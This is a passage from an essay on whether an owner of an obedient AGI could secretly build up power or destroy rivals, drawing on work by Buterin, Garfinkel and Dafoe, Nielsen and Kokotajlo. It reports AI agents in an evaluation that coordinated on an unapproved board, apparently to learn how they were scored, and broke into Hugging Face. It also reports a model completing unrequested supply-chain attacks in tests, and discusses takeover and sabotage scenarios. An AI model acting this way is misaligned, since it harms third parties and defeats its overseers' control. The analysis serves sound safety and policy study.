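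Over 20 doublings, small changes in the chance of discovery would greatly affect whether a build-up stays hidden. If somebody has a 20% chance of noticing during each doubling, the owner has about a 1% chance of staying hidden throughout. If the chance of noticing is 5%, the owner has a 36% chance. If ten ruthless owners each try this independently, the chance that at least one stays hidden is about 11% in the first case and 99% in the second. People who rely on detection therefore need a high chance of noticing each build-up, because there may be many.

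### From suspicion to action

An attack by OpenAI's agents gives some idea of how quickly people can trace what an AI has done. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its August 2026 technical report. METR's investigation, also from August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

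OpenAI made its finding nine days after the attack began. Holdings that doubled every 30 days would have grown by only 23% in that time. But Hugging Face had a break-in to investigate, and OpenAI had its agents' records. A factory in the desert might harm nobody until it was finished, and its owner would keep the records to himself. The incident is also weak evidence of how well an obedient AGI could hide one person's plans, because nobody had ordered these agents to attack anyone and they were running on a large company's computers.

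Once people knew about a build-up, they would need a way to stop it. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) considers what governments could do if AI became dangerous within about five years. He would start with legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. This would give data centres a strong reason to prevent unauthorised use of their processors. If he were convinced liability wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

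Registering AI hardware and verifying its location would make it harder to assemble a secret data centre from purchased chips. Buterin also describes industrial AI chips that would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. Each approval would cover all of these chips or none, so the bodies couldn't favour one owner over another.

Buterin wants to give humanity time to prepare, but an all-or-nothing pause would work poorly against a hidden owner. If the owner had already started making his own chips, the pause would stop everyone else's chips but not his. The others would stand still while his build-up doubled, letting him pull ahead. Location checks would be more useful against him, but only while he was still buying chips.

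Governments would also need grounds to act against someone who might just be a successful manufacturer. Regular inspections of all large sites would avoid singling anyone out. If inspectors also had to look for small or buried sites, they would need to watch nearly everyone, which raises Herd's worry again about who runs the surveillance.

### Destroying rivals instead of outgrowing them

An owner can also increase his share by destroying other people's resources. Suppose the bad actor with a millionth of what the others have destroys 99% of their resources and loses none of his own. He then has one ten-thousandth of what they have left. This helps him as much as 200 days of doubling would if their resources didn't grow, but the survivors still have 10,000 times as much as he does, and they now know that somebody is trying to kill them.

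To match the others by destruction alone, he would have to destroy all but a millionth of what they had. He could do better by disabling their AGIs and weapons and capturing the rest, since he would then own working factories. That attack would have to work almost everywhere at once, because anyone who kept a working AGI could use it to fight back or rebuild. He might also threaten to use a terrible weapon without using it, but people would have to believe that he was willing to carry out the threat and that giving in would make them safer.

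Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asks in an essay what it would take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs. According to Herd's summary, Byrnes focuses on vicious attacks in the near term, before people have secured society and its computer networks, and especially on attacks that trigger a full nuclear exchange. An attacker could do this with very few resources of its own because the weapons would belong to other people. Herd thinks such an attack is less likely than a takeover by an AGI's owner, because he expects AGIs mostly to follow instructions and the first groups that control them to avoid apocalyptic attacks.

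A ruthless owner would have less reason than a misaligned AI to start a nuclear war, because he and his supply of food, chips and electricity would have to survive it. He might take the risk if he already had self-sufficient factories underground or in space, and Herd imagines an attacker who has to "reboot a new civilization". But to have those factories, he would first need to complete much of the hidden build-up that an attack from a small base was supposed to make unnecessary.

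### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

Whether a small attacker can beat a large defender depends on the offence-defence balance. Writers often express it as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that using a single ratio assumes an attacker would need exactly $6 million to defeat a $2 million defence. The ratio may change as both sides spend more, even if no new kind of weapon appears.

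They show this with a simple model of software flaws. A program contains *N* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defenders find *D*, and the defenders fix everything they find. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defenders missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*,

as long as neither side has found them all. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have nine usable ones. If each finds 50, the number rises to 25. But if each finds 90, it falls back to nine, and if each finds all 100, nothing is left to exploit. Equal increases in spending first help the attacker and then the defenders.

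We can use the same model to test the claim that decent owners are safe because they have far more resources. Suppose a system has 10,000 flaws and the defenders find 1,000 times as many as a lone attacker.

| Flaws the defenders find | Flaws the attacker finds | Usable flaws the attacker can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 9,000 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 9,900 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 9,990 | 10 | 0.01 |

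Outspending the attacker 1,000 to one doesn't protect the defenders when they have found only half the flaws, because the attacker may need just one. Tyre relied on the same asymmetry, and *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* says it has often given offence the advantage. But by the last row, the attacker has only about a 1% chance of finding a usable flaw. Decent owners' wealth protects them well only if they spend enough of it to find almost every flaw.

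The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools' discoveries might overlap more than people's do, which would favour the defenders. This effect could be strong if everyone had the same AGI, because many other people's systems would probably find the same flaws as a bad actor's. The model also leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding and the people who never install fixes. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, but they think defenders would have a decisive advantage if their tools could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared.

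Recent tests suggest that attackers' tools are improving quickly. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI's performance on its cyber tasks was ahead of the earlier trend. In September, The Next Web reported results from the institute's simulated attacks on an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model went beyond its assigned targets and completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

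These results show what a model can do without its provider's safeguards, which is roughly what a thief would have. But the attacks took place in a simulation and the defenders' own AI is improving too, so we can't conclude that a thief could defeat the whole world's defences. The AI could also expose him by attacking targets he didn't choose.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also find this pattern outside software, in a model of an invasion across a border with ten possible crossing points. Each point can hold only a limited number of troops, and the attacker needs twice as many as the defender at a point to break through. If each side has enough troops to fill one point, the defender has to spread them thinly, and the attacker gets 80% of its force through by concentrating on a single crossing. If each side has enough to fill five, the defender can half-fill all ten, and nobody gets through.

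Defenders reach this stage only if they can cover every way in. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that might be possible against swarms of drones but probably not against missiles. Spending more on both attack and defence could therefore make people safer from one weapon and less safe from another, and a ruthless owner would choose the second.

History doesn't settle which effect will dominate. Some people find it reassuring that the rate of deaths in conflict shows no clear long-run trend, despite enormous changes in weapons. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between offense and defense. Nuclear weapons made it much easier to destroy a city, for example, but fear of retaliation has kept countries from using them since 1945.

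### If knowledge makes destruction cheap

Nielsen worries about a "recipe for ruin", a technology as cheap and easy to make as the bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment, but able to kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one. He thinks advanced AI could quickly uncover what might otherwise take centuries to find, because a deep understanding of nature can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to much of modern medicine and electronics, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons, and people couldn't have had those benefits without the weapons.

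His examples include an engineered pandemic and mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal molecules. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise such bacteria, and researchers who had been working towards them publicly gave up the work. He also mentions Ted Taylor, an American nuclear weapons designer who believed a bomb could be made very simply. Nobody has made one at home, probably because suitable nuclear material is scarce. An AGI could supply missing knowledge much more easily than missing uranium, so the danger depends partly on whether people lack the knowledge or the materials.

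Some people would use such a recipe. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, included scientists and engineers, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. According to a historian Nielsen cites, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens and affected thousands. Its leaders had the intention and a good deal of material, but they lacked the competence to do what they wanted. Nielsen fears that AI will supply that competence.

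The best direct test so far found no such benefit for beginners. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, novices attempted a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Of those who could use AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the set, compared with 6.6% of those who couldn't. So few people finished in either group that the difference means little, but the low completion rates suggest that advice alone doesn't make up for a lack of practical skill. The trial doesn't show what an expert could do with a 2026 model, and someone whose AGI controlled skilled robots wouldn't need that practical skill.

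Nielsen thinks the best reply to his argument is that safety measures will develop along with the dangers. People usually allow new technology and fix problems as they appear. The Montreal Protocol, for example, restricted the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Police work, AI itself and the screening of orders for genetic material could all help. Nielsen expects this to work well in the short term, but he doubts that institutions could keep up with a sudden jump in what individuals can do. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* explains why some technologies don't allow this approach. Engineers normally release an early version, see what goes wrong and improve it, but that isn't safe when the first failure might be a catastrophe.

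In a postscript criticizing his own essay, Nielsen imagines asking people in 5000 BC what would happen if everyone had access to 1,000 times as much destructive power. They would probably have predicted ruin, yet people developed laws, courts and democracy. He accepts the comparison but thinks it would be foolish to assume that governance will improve quickly enough this time.

Even if Nielsen is right about the danger, a recipe for ruin would be more useful to Aum Shinrikyo than to someone who wanted to rule the world, who would need to survive and have something left to rule. Cheap weapons of mass destruction are therefore a better argument against giving everyone an AGI than for thinking that bad actors would pull ahead. They would help someone seeking power mainly if he could protect himself from their effects or credibly threaten to use them.

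### Building the defences first

Buterin proposes developing protective technology faster than dangerous technology, without giving more power to a central authority. He calls this d/acc. The "d" stands for "defensive", "decentralized" and "democratic", among other things, and "acc" stands for "acceleration". Like Herd, he fears that if attacking is easy, spreading power widely risks either catastrophe or a permanent protector, but he thinks people can make attacking harder.

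Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) tests this idea on a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published that April. In one of its endings, a misaligned superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives one side extraordinary technology while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories, the second-strongest can install air filters and sensors in buildings.

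He estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it by three, and even simple ways of strengthening immunity could cut it by 1.5. Together, that is a factor of 18. A person with measles infects up to about 18 others where nobody is immune, so the measures could bring that down to about one, the level below which an outbreak dies out. The three figures are rough guesses, and multiplying them is valid only if each measure works as well alongside the others as it would alone.

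These defences don't have to work perfectly to deter someone with a lot to lose. The ruthless owner from earlier values winning at 3 and peace at 2. If he values a failed attack at 0, he will attack only when he thinks his chance of success is above two-thirds. Air filters and early warning might lower his estimate below that. They would do much less to deter a cult that welcomed its own destruction.

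Buterin is similarly optimistic about computer security. He expects that developers will eventually have AI that finds the flaws in their code before they release it, although he admits this is more hopeful than mainstream expert opinion. He also wants people to have AI on their own devices that protects them from manipulation. His argument only works if no single AI can take over every country's defences at once and local forces don't all depend on the same system. If a million people's AGIs shared a flaw, a bad actor who found it first might disable many of his opponents at once.

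Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, grants that a rival company with a friendly AI could foil any particular plan, including one that used biological weapons. But he thinks the rival would probably lose if its AI were six months behind, because the stronger AI could sabotage the defences or find a plan the rival hadn't considered. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. Tom Davidson replied that a six-month lag seemed fine, since building physical infrastructure widely enough for a takeover would take years.

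Another reader pointed out that in the AI 2027 scenario all the best AIs are on the same side, so they could refuse to build good defences or deliberately build poor ones. Obedient personal AGIs would remove much of this problem because they would work for a million different people. They would also start out equally capable, so a bad actor would first have to gain the kind of lead Kokotajlo fears. But other people would still have to decide to build the defences, and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts they would do so in time. In the same discussion, he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots can encourage.

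Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo also prefers armour where it is available, but notes that societies catch murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't practical. The better choice may depend on the threat. Filters and software fixes protect people even when nobody knows who the attacker is, so they are useful against an AGI owner nobody has noticed. But they don't slow the growth of his factories, which somebody would still have to find.
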